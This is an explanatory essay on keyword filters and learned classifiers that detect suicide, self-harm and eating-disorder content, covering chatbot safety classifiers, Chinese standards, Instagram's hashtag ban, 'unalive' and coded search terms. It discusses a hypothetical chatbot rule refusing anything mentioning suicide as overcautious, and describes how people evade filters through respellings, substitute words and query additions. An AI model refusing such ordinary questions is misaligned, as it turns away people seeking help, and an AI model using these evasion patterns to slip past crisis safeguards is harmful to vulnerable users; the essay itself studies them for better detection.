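# Keyword filters for vulnerable users and for people who try to evade them

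## How keyword filters and classifiers work, and who gets past them

A keyword filter, which researchers sometimes call a lexical filter, flags or blocks text that contains a word, phrase or pattern from a fixed list. Social platforms, search engines, schools, telehealth companies and chatbot providers have used these filters to find or stop messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as hate speech. The usual alternative is a learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as messages from people in crisis.

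Word lists are easy to evade because anyone who guesses which words are listed can avoid them. Some people argue that this matters much less when the purpose is to find people in distress, who are not trying to evade the filter. Whether this argument is right depends partly on what each kind of filter does with a message and partly on who is writing.

### Inside a keyword filter

A typical keyword filter first normalises the text by making capitals lowercase, stripping stray punctuation and spaces, and replacing accented or decorative characters with plain ones, so that one entry in the keyword list covers many ways of typing the same thing. It may then reduce words to their root form, so that "hurting" and "hurts" both become "hurt". Next, it compares the result with the list of words, phrases and patterns, and acts if it finds a match. A pattern can allow a gap between words, for example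 "hurt" followed within three words by "myself".

A keyword filter's errors depend on how its patterns are written. A filter that looks for the letters "die" will flag "diet" and "soldier". One that looks for the whole word avoids this, but still flags "I could die laughing". A pattern with "hurt" and "myself" matches a plain statement of intent, and also matches "I hurt myself at football" and "I would never hurt myself". Longer patterns remove some of these errors, but miss people who put the words in a slightly different order.

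When a filter finds a match, the operator may block the message, show a helpline number, alert staff, or make a term unsearchable, as Instagram did with some eating-disorder hashtags. The operator may also pass the match to another filter, as one telehealth company did when it ran a word list first and then a classifier on whatever the list caught.

Keyword lists cost almost nothing to run, a school or clinic can add a word and have it working within hours, and anyone can see why the filter flagged a message. But a message that contains nothing on the list always passes, however alarming a human reader would find it.

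### Inside a learned classifier

To build a classifier, annotators read a large number of messages and label each one, say as "crisis" or "not crisis". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores on those examples come close to the labels, so nobody writes a list of which words count. The trained model gives weight to combinations of words and their order, and larger models also use the surrounding conversation. This is how a classifier can score the football injury low and the statement of intent high.

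The classifier gives each new message a score, perhaps 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and messages that score above it are flagged. With a threshold of 0.7, this message passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags it, along with every harmless message that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. When a classifier misses a crisis, it has therefore often detected some risk but scored the message too low. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that when its filters failed to block something they should have, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity of the content, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds.

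The labels limit what the model can learn. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were rating replies, not users' messages, but deciding which messages show a crisis is probably no easier. Training examples also reflect the habits of the people who wrote and labelled them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, warns that safety classifiers often flag too much content related to marginalised groups, and notes the same problem in languages other than English, including German.

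### What chatbots use today

The Columbia proceedings describe safety classifiers as widespread in most chat applications, but providers place them at different points. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. In August 2025, OpenAI described classifiers that check ChatGPT's responses and block those that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. A filter on responses is probably harder to evade through word choice alone, because the user rewords only the question.

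China's national standard GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires providers to check what users type using "keywords, classification models, and other means". Where a model runs on the user's own device, providers must use keyword libraries or similar technology to review the model's output, and must update the library regularly.

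A provider's keyword library should hold at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week, according to an appendix that the current standard, GB/T 45654, marks as "for reference". This is softer than the earlier document of February 2024, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which gave the keyword library its own section in the main text. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, lists the current standard as recommended, not mandatory. Providers still have reason to follow it because its introduction includes the filing and registration of AI services among its uses. In June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced plans for 29 mandatory standards, including one for AI agents, but none of them replaces GB/T 45654.

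Under the appendix, the Chinese keyword library should cover 17 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination and need at least 100 each. None of the 17 is explicitly about suicide or self-harm. The standard's full list has 31 risks, including danger to another person's physical or mental health, and the classification models should cover all of them. The best-known official call for a word list is therefore directed largely at political speech, where many writers know that filters exist.

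China's rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They require a provider that detects suicidal intent to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In the United States, New York's law on AI companions has required suicide-related detection and crisis referrals since 5 November 2025, as the law firm William Fry notes. California already bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to a California Assembly bill analysis.

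### Measuring a filter

Four quantities describe how well a filter works, here for a filter that looks for crises:

- Recall is the share of real crises that the filter flags. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real crises. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags anyway.
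- Prevalence is the share of all messages that are real crises.

Suppose that a service receives 100,000 messages and 500 of them are crises, a prevalence of 0.5%. A word list with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate finds 450 of the crises, but it also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless messages. A classifier with the same recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate produces only about 498 false alarms. If the senders of half the crisis messages reword them and evade the word list, and the list still catches 90% of the rest, it finds 225 crises and its overall recall falls to 45%.

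| Filter | Crises found | False alarms | All flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 | 90% | 8% |
| Classifier | 450 | about 498 | about 948 | 90% | 47% |
| Word list, half reword | 225 | 4,975 | 5,200 | 45% | 4% |

The harmless messages do the damage to precision, simply because there are so many of them. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

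Rewording halves the number of crises found but doesn't change the number of false alarms, because people who were never in crisis have no reason to change how they write. Reviewers then have to open 23 flags to find one crisis, up from 12. The total number of flags falls by only 4%, from 5,425 to 5,200, so an operator who monitors the volume of alerts could easily miss that the filter is finding half as many crises as before.

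In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a tenth of the rate assumed in the example. At that rate, the word list's precision drops below 1%, and the classifier's drops to about 8%, the same as the word list's in the example. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

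A false-positive rate that is small per message can still affect a large share of users, because each message is another chance for an error. If errors were independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once by the word list and about a 10% chance with the classifier. The true figures would be lower, since people repeat their favourite expressions and errors therefore cluster.

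Some filters instead raise few false alarms but miss many unsafe posts. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of the 27 and none of the harmless posts, so its recall was 22% and its precision 100%. The precision figure rests on only six posts, and the researchers found false positives in a separate sample, including body art that resembled self-harm. Ten of the unsafe posts were of kinds that Bluesky labels automatically, and the service caught six of them. The other 17 were of kinds left to human moderators, who mostly see what users report, and none of those posts carried a label.

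The Bluesky researchers could calculate recall only because they read posts that nobody had flagged. Doing the same for suicide would take a lot of reading. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence, about one in 2,000 randomly sampled messages would involve a crisis, so finding 27 would mean reading about 54,000. Many operators probably know their precision fairly well but have little idea of their recall.

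Even careful measurements of accuracy go out of date because the way people write changes over time. This change, called drift, makes both keyword lists and trained models less accurate. New slang lowers recall, and a crisis phrase that becomes a joke raises the false-positive rate. The weekly update in the Chinese standard is one response to drift. A classifier instead needs new labelled examples, which take longer to produce than a new list entry.

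### Vulnerable users and evaders

A vulnerable user is a person at raised risk of harm, for example through suicidal thoughts, an eating disorder or young age. An evader is a person who knows or suspects that a filter exists and words a text to get past it. The first term describes a person's risk and the second describes their behavior, so someone can be both. Anthropic, for instance, requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over. Its classifiers flag users who state a younger age, and in December 2025 the company was developing another to pick up subtler signs. A 15-year-old who mentions a school year in passing is vulnerable but not evading, while one who claims to be 19 is equally vulnerable and is also hiding what the classifier looks for.

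People in distress differ in whether they want others to notice. Some do, and they use plain words, so a word list works well for them. Others don't think about the filter. They write to a friend or a chatbot in whatever words come to them, and the list works if those words are on it. A third group hides their distress from parents or a doctor, or because they fear that the police will come to the door. They may avoid every word on the list even if they have never heard of a keyword filter, or they may write nothing at all.

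Some people evade filters to keep a post up or to get an answer that a chatbot would otherwise refuse. Many of them are not in distress, and may be trolls or novelists researching a plot. But a person in crisis who wants harmful information also has a motive to evade filters, and the reassuring reply about distressed users leaves out this case.

Someone who writes plainly at first may try to evade the filter after a refusal by rewording the next message. Users can tell that a filter exists when it visibly blocks a message, but not when it silently alerts a counsellor. How an operator responds to a match may therefore affect how many people later try to evade the filter.

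A miss can also be accidental. A list can miss a misspelled word or slang that its writers don't use, and an English list misses a message in Portuguese. The hardest of these messages to catch are indirect, such as when a person gives away a pet or says that everyone will soon have less to worry about. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI responded by having a model write short notes about earlier safety-relevant context, which are kept for a limited time. In the company's own tests on difficult cases, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm within one long conversation, and by 39% across separate conversations with the model that was then ChatGPT's default. A filter that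 reads one message at a time, whether a list or a classifier, cannot use this earlier context.

A keyword filter's recall falls when it misses a message, whether or not the writer meant to evade it. But the writer's intent can affect how long a fix lasts. Adding a common misspelling to the list helps until the language changes, because people who misspell the word will keep doing so. If the list adds a substitute that people use for a word they expect the filter to catch, they may switch to another.

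### The argument for word lists

The case for using a keyword filter with people in distress, in spite of how easily others evade it, has four premises:

1. Vulnerable users do not evade.
2. People who do not evade use the words on the list.
3. So a list finds vulnerable users.
4. The list's false alarms cost little.

If all four hold, a simple keyword list is good enough for this purpose, and evasion is a problem for moderating spam and abuse.

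The claim that vulnerable users do not evade filters can be true in one setting and false in another. A patient who writes to a clinic has usually gone there for help, while a teenager on a school laptop may know that staff receive alerts. The claim can fail even if only half of people in crisis evade the filter. In the invented example, recall fell from 90% to 45% when half did.

The claim that everyone else uses the listed words gets less attention but matters just as much. If every evader succeeds, recall is the share of people in crisis who do not evade, multiplied by the share of those people who use a listed word. In the example, recall was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45%. If nobody evaded but only half used a listed word, recall would be 50%, which is almost as bad. Even when people in distress are sincere, they may not describe their distress literally.

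These two claims are meant to imply that a keyword list finds vulnerable users, and they do, but only in a narrow sense of "finds". The person has to write something in a place that the filter scans. And when 11 out of 12 flags are false, a person or another system still has to pick out the real one.

How much harm a false alarm does depends almost entirely on the action it triggers. Anthropic's banner appears even for fiction about suicide, but seeing a helpline number does a novelist very little harm. False alarms are a greater burden when people have to review them. At two minutes per message, the word list's 4,975 false alarms would take 166 hours to review, and the classifier's about 17. Under China's companion rules, a mistaken detection could lead to an alarming call to a user's mother. The Chinese standard for generative AI also has providers suspend service to users who repeatedly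 enter forbidden content, so an imprecise word list could lock out people who have done nothing wrong.

Refusing to answer has drawbacks that are easy to miss because it looks cautious. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, a co-author of the research covered in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, could imagine risk-averse lawyers adopting the rule "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question", but said the researchers did not want this. Such a rule is a keyword filter with one entry, and it would turn away students, journalists, and people who have had suicidal thoughts and are asking where to find help.

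## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags

In April 2012 Instagram changed how its search handled hashtags about eating disorders, and vulnerable people's evasion of this word list is well documented. A hashtag is a label such as #anorexia that users add to a post so that strangers can find it. Some people who used these tags belonged to pro-eating-disorder communities, whose members treat anorexia or bulimia as a way of life and give each other advice and support. Many of these members were ill themselves.

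Instagram had faced critical press coverage when it introduced its new rules, eleven days after announcing its sale to Facebook. According to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, Instagram made some tags unsearchable, put a warning over others with a link to the National Eating Disorders Association, and disabled accounts that promoted eating disorders. Georgia Tech's summary of research on the ban, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, explains that people could still put a banned tag under a post, but searching for the tag no longer brought the post up. Unlike a clinic's word list, which is used to identify people, Instagram's list was meant to keep users from finding material.

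### What happened to the tags

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied about 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 (the abstract gives 2.5 million). They looked for altered versions, which they called lexical variants, of 17 tags that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning. They gathered tags that resembled one of the 17, and human raters judged 672 of these to be variants, or almost 40 per original tag. Nearly a third were variants of #thighgap (107) or #anorexia (99).

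The researchers measured how far each variant had moved from its original using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into the other. For example, turning "thighgap" into "thyghgapp", the spelling in the paper's title, takes one replacement ("i" becomes "y") and one insertion (a second "p"), so the edit distance is 2. The variants moved further from their originals over time. A filter that tolerates one wrong letter would therefore catch some early variants and miss many later ones. Raising the tolerance would soon make the filter match unrelated words, since even "diet" and "died" are only one change apart.

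The ban reduced use of the tags it covered by 52% on average, even though people could still post them. Variants of a tag appeared in 70% fewer posts on average than the tag itself, so in most cases they probably did not make up for the drop. But a few groups of variants came to be used more than the original tags. Posts with variants also received 30% more likes and 15% more comments, and had more tags about self-harm.

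Georgia Tech's headline for these results said the ban "makes it worse", and its announcement said users had driven up participation by as much as 30%. The 30% is an average per post. If there are 30 variant posts for every 100 original ones, and each gets 1.3 times as many likes as an original, the variants get about 39% as many likes in total. Stevie Chancellor, who led the study, told the university that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms", which is a stronger claim than a 52% fall supports.

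The ban may have done very little to stop someone determined to find the material. Hannah Coombs, who entered treatment for anorexia in October 2013, told BuzzFeed News that the hashtags had seemed to multiply overnight through deliberate misspellings. She said she could still find things just as easily, and thought the ban had almost made the problem worse because a couple of tags had become hundreds.

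### How many users were evading

Not all of the 672 variants are evasions. BuzzFeed News's examples for #anorexia include the English adjective #anorexic and its French equivalent, #anorexique. Others are plurals or look like typing errors. Raters can judge whether one tag resembles another, but they can't tell why somebody typed it. Edit distance doesn't show intent either. "Anorexique" is three changes away from "anorexia", further than the deliberate "thyghgapp" is from its original, but a French teenager who used it may never have heard of the ban.

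Chancellor and colleagues' best evidence of deliberate evasion is that variants spread after Instagram acted and then grew more complex. Typing errors and foreign words should appear at a fairly steady rate with or without a ban. Instagram's growth explains part of this change, perhaps a large part. It went from 1 million to 15 million users in 2011 alone, and a larger, more international group of users makes more typing errors in more languages. But growth alone less easily explains why the spellings moved steadily further from the originals. Together with Coombs's account, this makes deliberate evasion the most likely explanation for much of the increase, though 672 is too high a count of evasive tags.

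The number of tags is also a poor measure of the number of people. Few users posted under both the original tags and the variants. Taken at face value, this means only a small minority of people who used the original tags went on to respell them, which would support the argument that vulnerable users do not evade filters.

The overlap may understate evasion. Someone whose account Instagram disabled could return under a new name and be counted as a different user. Someone who joined in 2013 and picked up the variants from friends would never have used an original tag. A person who responded to the ban by leaving off hashtags would look like someone who had stopped. The accidental variants have the opposite effect. The study therefore can't show what share of people with eating disorders on Instagram evaded the ban, and the overlap alone is no evidence that the share was small.

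### The evaders may have been the more vulnerable users

A Georgia Tech study found that posts with variants of the banned hashtags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than other posts about eating disorders did. The study can't show whether the ban drove people to darker material, because it compares posts under two sets of tags, mostly by different people, and has no comparison group unaffected by the ban.

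The difference could arise without anyone changing what they post. Suppose, for example, that 100 people use a tag and 20 of them write about self-harm. After the ban, 60 of the other 80 lose interest, but only two of the 20 do. Of the 38 who carry on under new spellings, 18 write about self-harm, so the share has risen from 20% to 47%. Such uneven dropout seems quite plausible, since the people who most depend on a community have the most reason to learn its new spellings.

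Instagram may have removed the worst posts under the original tags before the researchers collected their data, which would make the originals look milder than they had been. The extra likes may come partly from Instagram's growth, because most variants are newer than the originals and had a larger audience. Munmun De Choudhury, a co-author, suggested another reason for the likes, which was that a search now turned up dozens of similar tags and gave people more to look at. BuzzFeed News reported that the researchers did not attribute the increase to the ban.

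A better study would track the same users before and after the ban and compare them with similar users on a platform where the tags stayed searchable. Tumblr might have worked as the comparison because it showed a help message but still returned results, although it had also announced that it would remove some blogs.

The posts that escaped the list were on average more worrying than the ones it covered. For the argument about word lists, this matters more than whether the ban made people worse or only separated the more severe cases from the milder ones. An operator using those 17 tags to find people who needed help would have tended to find the milder cases. Recall doesn't show this because it counts every missed post equally. The study measured what people wrote, not how ill they were, so the link to medical risk is an inference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that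 evaders are mostly trolls and that vulnerable people write plainly.

De Choudhury thought Instagram should stop making tags unsearchable, partly because constantly changing tags make it harder for a platform to identify who needs help. She preferred showing messages with links to help, and adding recovery-related posts to the feeds of people whose searches suggested a problem.

### Users who leave out hashtags

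A study that starts from hashtags misses people who don't use them. To find these users for *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) searched account names and profile descriptions on Instagram and found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed eating-disorder terms as topics and found 50 blogs through the site's recommendations.

| Platform | Posts read | Posts with a hashtag | Share |
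|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 | 35% |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 | 22% |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 | 30% |

Combining this with the earlier study gives a rough estimate of how many posts a hashtag list can catch. If 30 posts use variant hashtags for every 100 that use the originals, a list of the originals catches 100 out of 130 tagged posts, or 77%. If only 30% of posts have a hashtag at all, the list catches about 23% of all posts. The two studies cover different years and samples, and Gerrard counted hashtags of any kind, so the real figure could be quite different. Still, in this calculation, leaving out hashtags lowers recall far more than respelling them does.

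Gerrard attributes the missing hashtags partly to users' awareness of moderation. This is probably true of some users, but she doesn't compare these accounts with ordinary ones, and many people post photographs without hashtags for no particular reason. Choosing accounts by their profiles or from a site's recommendations may also favour people who already have followers and no longer need strangers to find them.

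The profiles are better evidence that users had moderators in mind. Many included what Gerrard calls "disclaimers of denial", such as "not-pro-anything", addressed partly to whoever might be checking. Some told followers that they had a back-up account in case the main one was shut down, or that a past account had been removed. Users also signalled to one another by listing their current and target weights in abbreviations. Fitness and nutrition accounts often use the same abbreviations, so a keyword filter that looked for them would also flag people who were just training. Human moderators have only a few seconds to make a distinction that Gerrard needed a long time with the posts to learn.

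These users hoped to be found and understood by people like themselves but not by the platform, their parents or the press, so a word list can't serve them.

Gerrard also questions whom the ban was for. It seems designed to protect curious newcomers who might be drawn in, and it may work reasonably well for them, because they search for the obvious word and get a blank page or a warning. People already inside the community never encounter the block, because the platforms recommend the material to them and they don't need to search. When Gerrard followed "bulimia" as a topic on Tumblr, an automated message directly beneath a notice offering support promised that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on the dashboard.

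### What removal does to people

*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) describes people who stopped talking instead of respelling a tag or leaving it out. It draws on interviews with 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation on Instagram, Tumblr, Reddit and other sites. Most of these removals probably began with a report from another user rather than a word list, and the interviewees often never learned which. Everyone in the sample had experienced a removal, so the interviews show how removal can affect a person but not how often it has those effects.

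Dani, aged 20, kept a Tumblr blog about her eating disorder and deliberately avoided features that would make it easy to find. Tumblr deleted it anyway and never answered her appeal. She lost the people there who used to tell her that she wasn't alone, and felt depressed because she had nobody to talk to. She opened new accounts but now mostly reads without posting, for fear that somebody will "find a reason to make me disappear". When a user stops writing, a filter has nothing to flag or miss, so the operator's figures may even improve.

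Some removals affected people who were trying to recover. Instagram took down a selfie by Grace, whose account was about regaining weight, because she looked too thin, and she felt "unworthy to be seen". Rereading old posts had helped Andrea in her recovery by showing her how much less often the obsessive thoughts came. Deleting posts destroys that kind of record. After Reddit banned a large support forum, one former member wrote that they were really trying to recover and now felt like purging.

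The interviews are also relevant to the claim that false alarms do little harm. Marie received a helpline number when MyFitnessPal, a calorie-tracking app, closed an account she had used for nearly a decade. She felt insulted and took the message to mean "now please go away". Feuston and colleagues accept that helplines benefit some people, but they object to offering a phone number as a replacement for the friends and the record that the platform has just removed. People might react quite differently to the same number beside a post that stays up, though the interviews don't test this.

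### Blocked searches since 2024

Meta, which owns Instagram, still relies on blocked search terms. It announced in *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) that it would start hiding results for terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and direct people to expert resources instead.

Child-safety groups and researchers tested these blocks with teen test accounts for Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025). Slightly misspelled searches still returned harmful material. In one case, Meta's AI assistant identified a misspelled search as being about eating disorders, while the results below it on the same screen recommended accounts with eating-disorder content. Meta had a learned model that could identify the topic of the search, but its search filter apparently didn't use it. The report also notes that Instagram had publicised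 its block on #edrecovery, which literally refers to recovery from an eating disorder. When the testers typed only part of the tag, Instagram suggested alternatives that led to similar content.

Meta called the report misleading, but Reuters' *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025) confirmed some of its findings in a separate test. A trivial variation on a blocked phrase brought up anorexia-related posts. Ordinary normalisation would have removed the variation, so the failure was due to a badly maintained list rather than a clever evasion. In internal documents seen by Reuters, safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. A spokesman said that Meta had since fixed the weak search restrictions by combining a new automated system with human input.

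A few weeks later, Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) announced that the blocks for teenagers would extend to words such as "alcohol" and "gore", and said Meta was "working to make sure" the blocks also covered misspellings. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings* (2026) repeated the statement about misspellings in May 2026, fourteen years after users first evaded the original ban by changing spellings.

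TikTok went through the same sequence faster. In June 2025 it blocked #SkinnyTok, a tag for extreme weight loss, after pressure from European regulators, and a misspelling replaced it within about a day, according to Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok*. Catching misspellings would not be enough. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users also adopt innocent words because blocking those words would affect everyone else who uses them. Some substitutes pass into ordinary speech, as has happened with words for suicide.

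Still, platforms would not necessarily do better to leave the material alone. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) compares eating-disorder discussions on X, Reddit and TikTok. It finds that people sought support in similar ways on all three, but that weaker moderation, as on X, allowed echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia talk. The platforms differ in many other ways, so moderation may not explain the difference, but the finding is consistent with the drop in use of the banned tags in 2012.

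Blocking a search term doesn't stop an app from recommending harmful videos, and recommendations may well matter more than search. *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* (Shrestha, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok's algorithm showed people with eating disorders 4,343% more harmful eating-disorder content than it showed other people, or about 44 times as much. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes internal Meta research in which teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw significantly more content close to eating disorders on the app than others did.

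People who have had eating disorders disagree about what a filter should catch. Shrestha and colleagues spoke to 12 professionals and 18 people with a history of an eating disorder. One of the 18 wanted a ban on any post in which someone gives their weight or calorie limit. A filter that looks for numbers and units could catch many of these posts. But Andrea, in the earlier interviews, had wanted to include specific numbers in a post to a support forum and was frustrated that she felt unable to.

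## Substitute words for suicide on TikTok and in search engines

The people who respelled Instagram's eating-disorder hashtags were mostly writing for one another. "Unalive", a substitute for "suicide" that became popular on TikTok, has spread much further, and many people who use it today are probably not thinking about filters.

### How "unalive" became an ordinary word

Young TikTok users began using "unalive" during the pandemic as a stealthy replacement for "suicide", according to Truthdig's *‘Unalived’ by a Thousand Cuts*. TikTok's strict moderation affected some people who were trying to reach viewers with depression or suicidal thoughts with sincere videos. By 2023 the word had spread to other sites and could also mean murder and other kinds of death.

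It is unclear how much of this caution was necessary. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) notes that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices, so users have to guess. People from marginalised groups expressed the most fear that TikTok would suppress their posts.

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* calls such substitutes "algospeak" and connects them to what users know about the platform's algorithms. For the paper, Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022, all of whom had already used a substitute in their videos. Most of the creators had concluded that TikTok scanned captions and on-screen text for keywords, and one suspected a secret list of unapproved words. Many had worked this out by trial and error. One creator made educational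 videos about sexual assault, and TikTok removed one that contained the word "harassment", apparently because it mistook the video for harassment. The creator found that the word caused no trouble when partly masked.

These creators evaded TikTok's filters, but they said they were mostly trying to post things that its rules allow. None of the 19 mainly made videos about mental health, so the interviews can't show how many people use substitutes to talk about their own depression. Some people clearly feel they have to. In CKPGToday's *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide*, Amber Samuels, a therapist in Washington, D.C., who has used "unalive" on her own accounts, says that avoiding the real word makes these conversations possible on social media, but she thinks it also risks adding to the silence and shame around suicide.

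Samuels has heard clients say "unalive" in speech, where there is no filter to evade. The linguist Adam Aleksic says in The Shield's *No More Killing—Only Unaliving* (2025) that many adolescents use the word when they are uncomfortable talking about death, because it sounds less scary. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), a study of TikTok, finds that substitutes in general have spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people use them to be creative or to show which side they are on. Using the word also doesn't mean that someone is hiding. Andrea Beltrama, a linguistics researcher, told The Herald that anyone who says "unalive" intends to communicate something about suicide and assumes that the listener will understand.

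### What this means for chatbots

A teenager who learned "unalive" from videos may type it to a chatbot without knowing that it began as a way around moderation. A keyword list that contains only the older words will miss the message, so one company's video moderation can reduce the recall of another company's chatbot filter.

A substitute word for suicide is poor evidence that a user is trying to trick the model. A provider that relies on it could refuse to talk to someone who has described their distress in the word most familiar to them.

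Adding "unalive" to the keyword list should be a lasting fix for people who use the word out of habit, but it would also cause false alarms. Steven Adelsheim, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, described young people using the word as a "flip descriptor", and the filter would flag their jokes as well as talk about murders in films and video games.

TikTok already recognised some substitutes by 2022. When the interviewers searched the app for 70 of them, three returned no videos. One of those three, a phrase for suicide, brought up a helpline instead. "Unalive" still returned videos, including one about suicide awareness. Creators had noticed that TikTok recognised altered spellings more easily than new words. One would expect this of a keyword filter, because normalisation can undo a respelling but can't link a new word to the one it replaces.

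### Coded searches and data voids

People also type coded words into search engines, which can return harmful pages even if no filter has made a mistake. Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues studied this for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in *One Click Away*. In March 2023 they entered 30 terms about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL. Some terms were common phrases, and others were coded words that the researchers had collected from online communities. They took up to 100 links from each web, image and video search, 37,647 in total, and at least two people classified each link.

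The researchers judged that 22% of the links led to content that celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. Another 22% led to help or education, and the rest were ambiguous or irrelevant. The harmful share was highest for eating disorders, at 29%, and lowest for suicide, at 12%. The 50% figure for image searches in Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) is the share of all harmful links that came from image searches, not the share of image results that were harmful. That share was 28%, compared with 20% for web results and 16% for videos.

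Ofcom also reported that people were six times as likely to find harmful content when they used coded terms. This figure comes from the 22%, of which coded terms accounted for 19 percentage points and common ones for 3. But the true ratio depends heavily on how many of the 30 terms were coded, and the study doesn't include that number. If every term returned the same number of links, the results would be as follows.

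| Coded terms out of 30 | Harmful share, coded | Harmful share, common | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 4.5% | 12.7 |
| 15 | 38% | 6% | 6.3 |
| 20 | 28.5% | 9% | 3.2 |
| 25 | 22.8% | 18% | 1.3 |

The sixfold figure is right if about half the terms were coded, which is plausible. But if 25 were coded, coded and uncoded terms would be nearly equally risky.

Jussim and colleagues partly attribute the difference to "data voids". A search engine ranks the pages that match a query. For a common word, these include pages from health services, charities and newspapers, which the search engine can put first. If only one community uses a word, nearly all the matching pages come from that community. They illustrate this with an imaginary society that disapproves of dancing, where dancers write "d@nse" to find each other. A search for "dance" would also find pages by people who warn against it,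 but a search for "d@nse" would find almost only dancers' pages.

Filtering may also explain some of the difference, since a filter that recognizes "dance" may not recognize "d@nse". The study can't separate the two causes, which need different remedies, because adding the coded word to a filter removes harmful pages but doesn't create helpful ones. A void can also fill by itself. Newspapers and linguists have written so much about "unalive" that a search for it probably finds plenty of harmless pages, while a term that few outsiders know remains risky.

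The researchers left safe-search settings off, so a child with those settings on would probably have seen fewer harmful results. The first two people to classify a link agreed only 69% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. The study counts harmful results but doesn't measure a filter's recall, which would require knowing how many harmful pages each search engine had already removed.

### When Google shows a helpline

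Since 2010 Google has shown a box with a helpline number above the results of some searches about suicide. Google doesn't publish the rule that triggers the box, so Mario Haim, Florian Arendt and Sebastian Scherr have tested it with programs that open a fresh browser, type a query at human speed and record whether the box appears. *Abyss or Shelter?* first examined whether a person's earlier searches affected the results. Whether the box appeared depended on the wording of the query, not on earlier searches.

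Wording can greatly affect how often a search engine shows a suicide-prevention box. Haim, Scherr and Arendt, in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, ran 215,999 automated searches from four US states in late 2019. The box appeared for 99.7% of plain queries about ways to die by suicide, 52.4% of queries with an unrelated word added, such as "tractor", and 24.6% of queries with the name of a drug added. For one drug, the box did not appear in any of more than 24,000 searches.

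A filter that looked for a phrase anywhere in the query would still have found it after the extra word was added, so Google's system probably worked differently. For example, it may have compared the whole query with a list of known queries, or given it a score that the added word pushed below a threshold. Either way, a person could miss seeing the helpline without trying to evade the system. Someone who adds a drug's name to such a search is only being more specific, and may be in greater danger than someone who doesn't.

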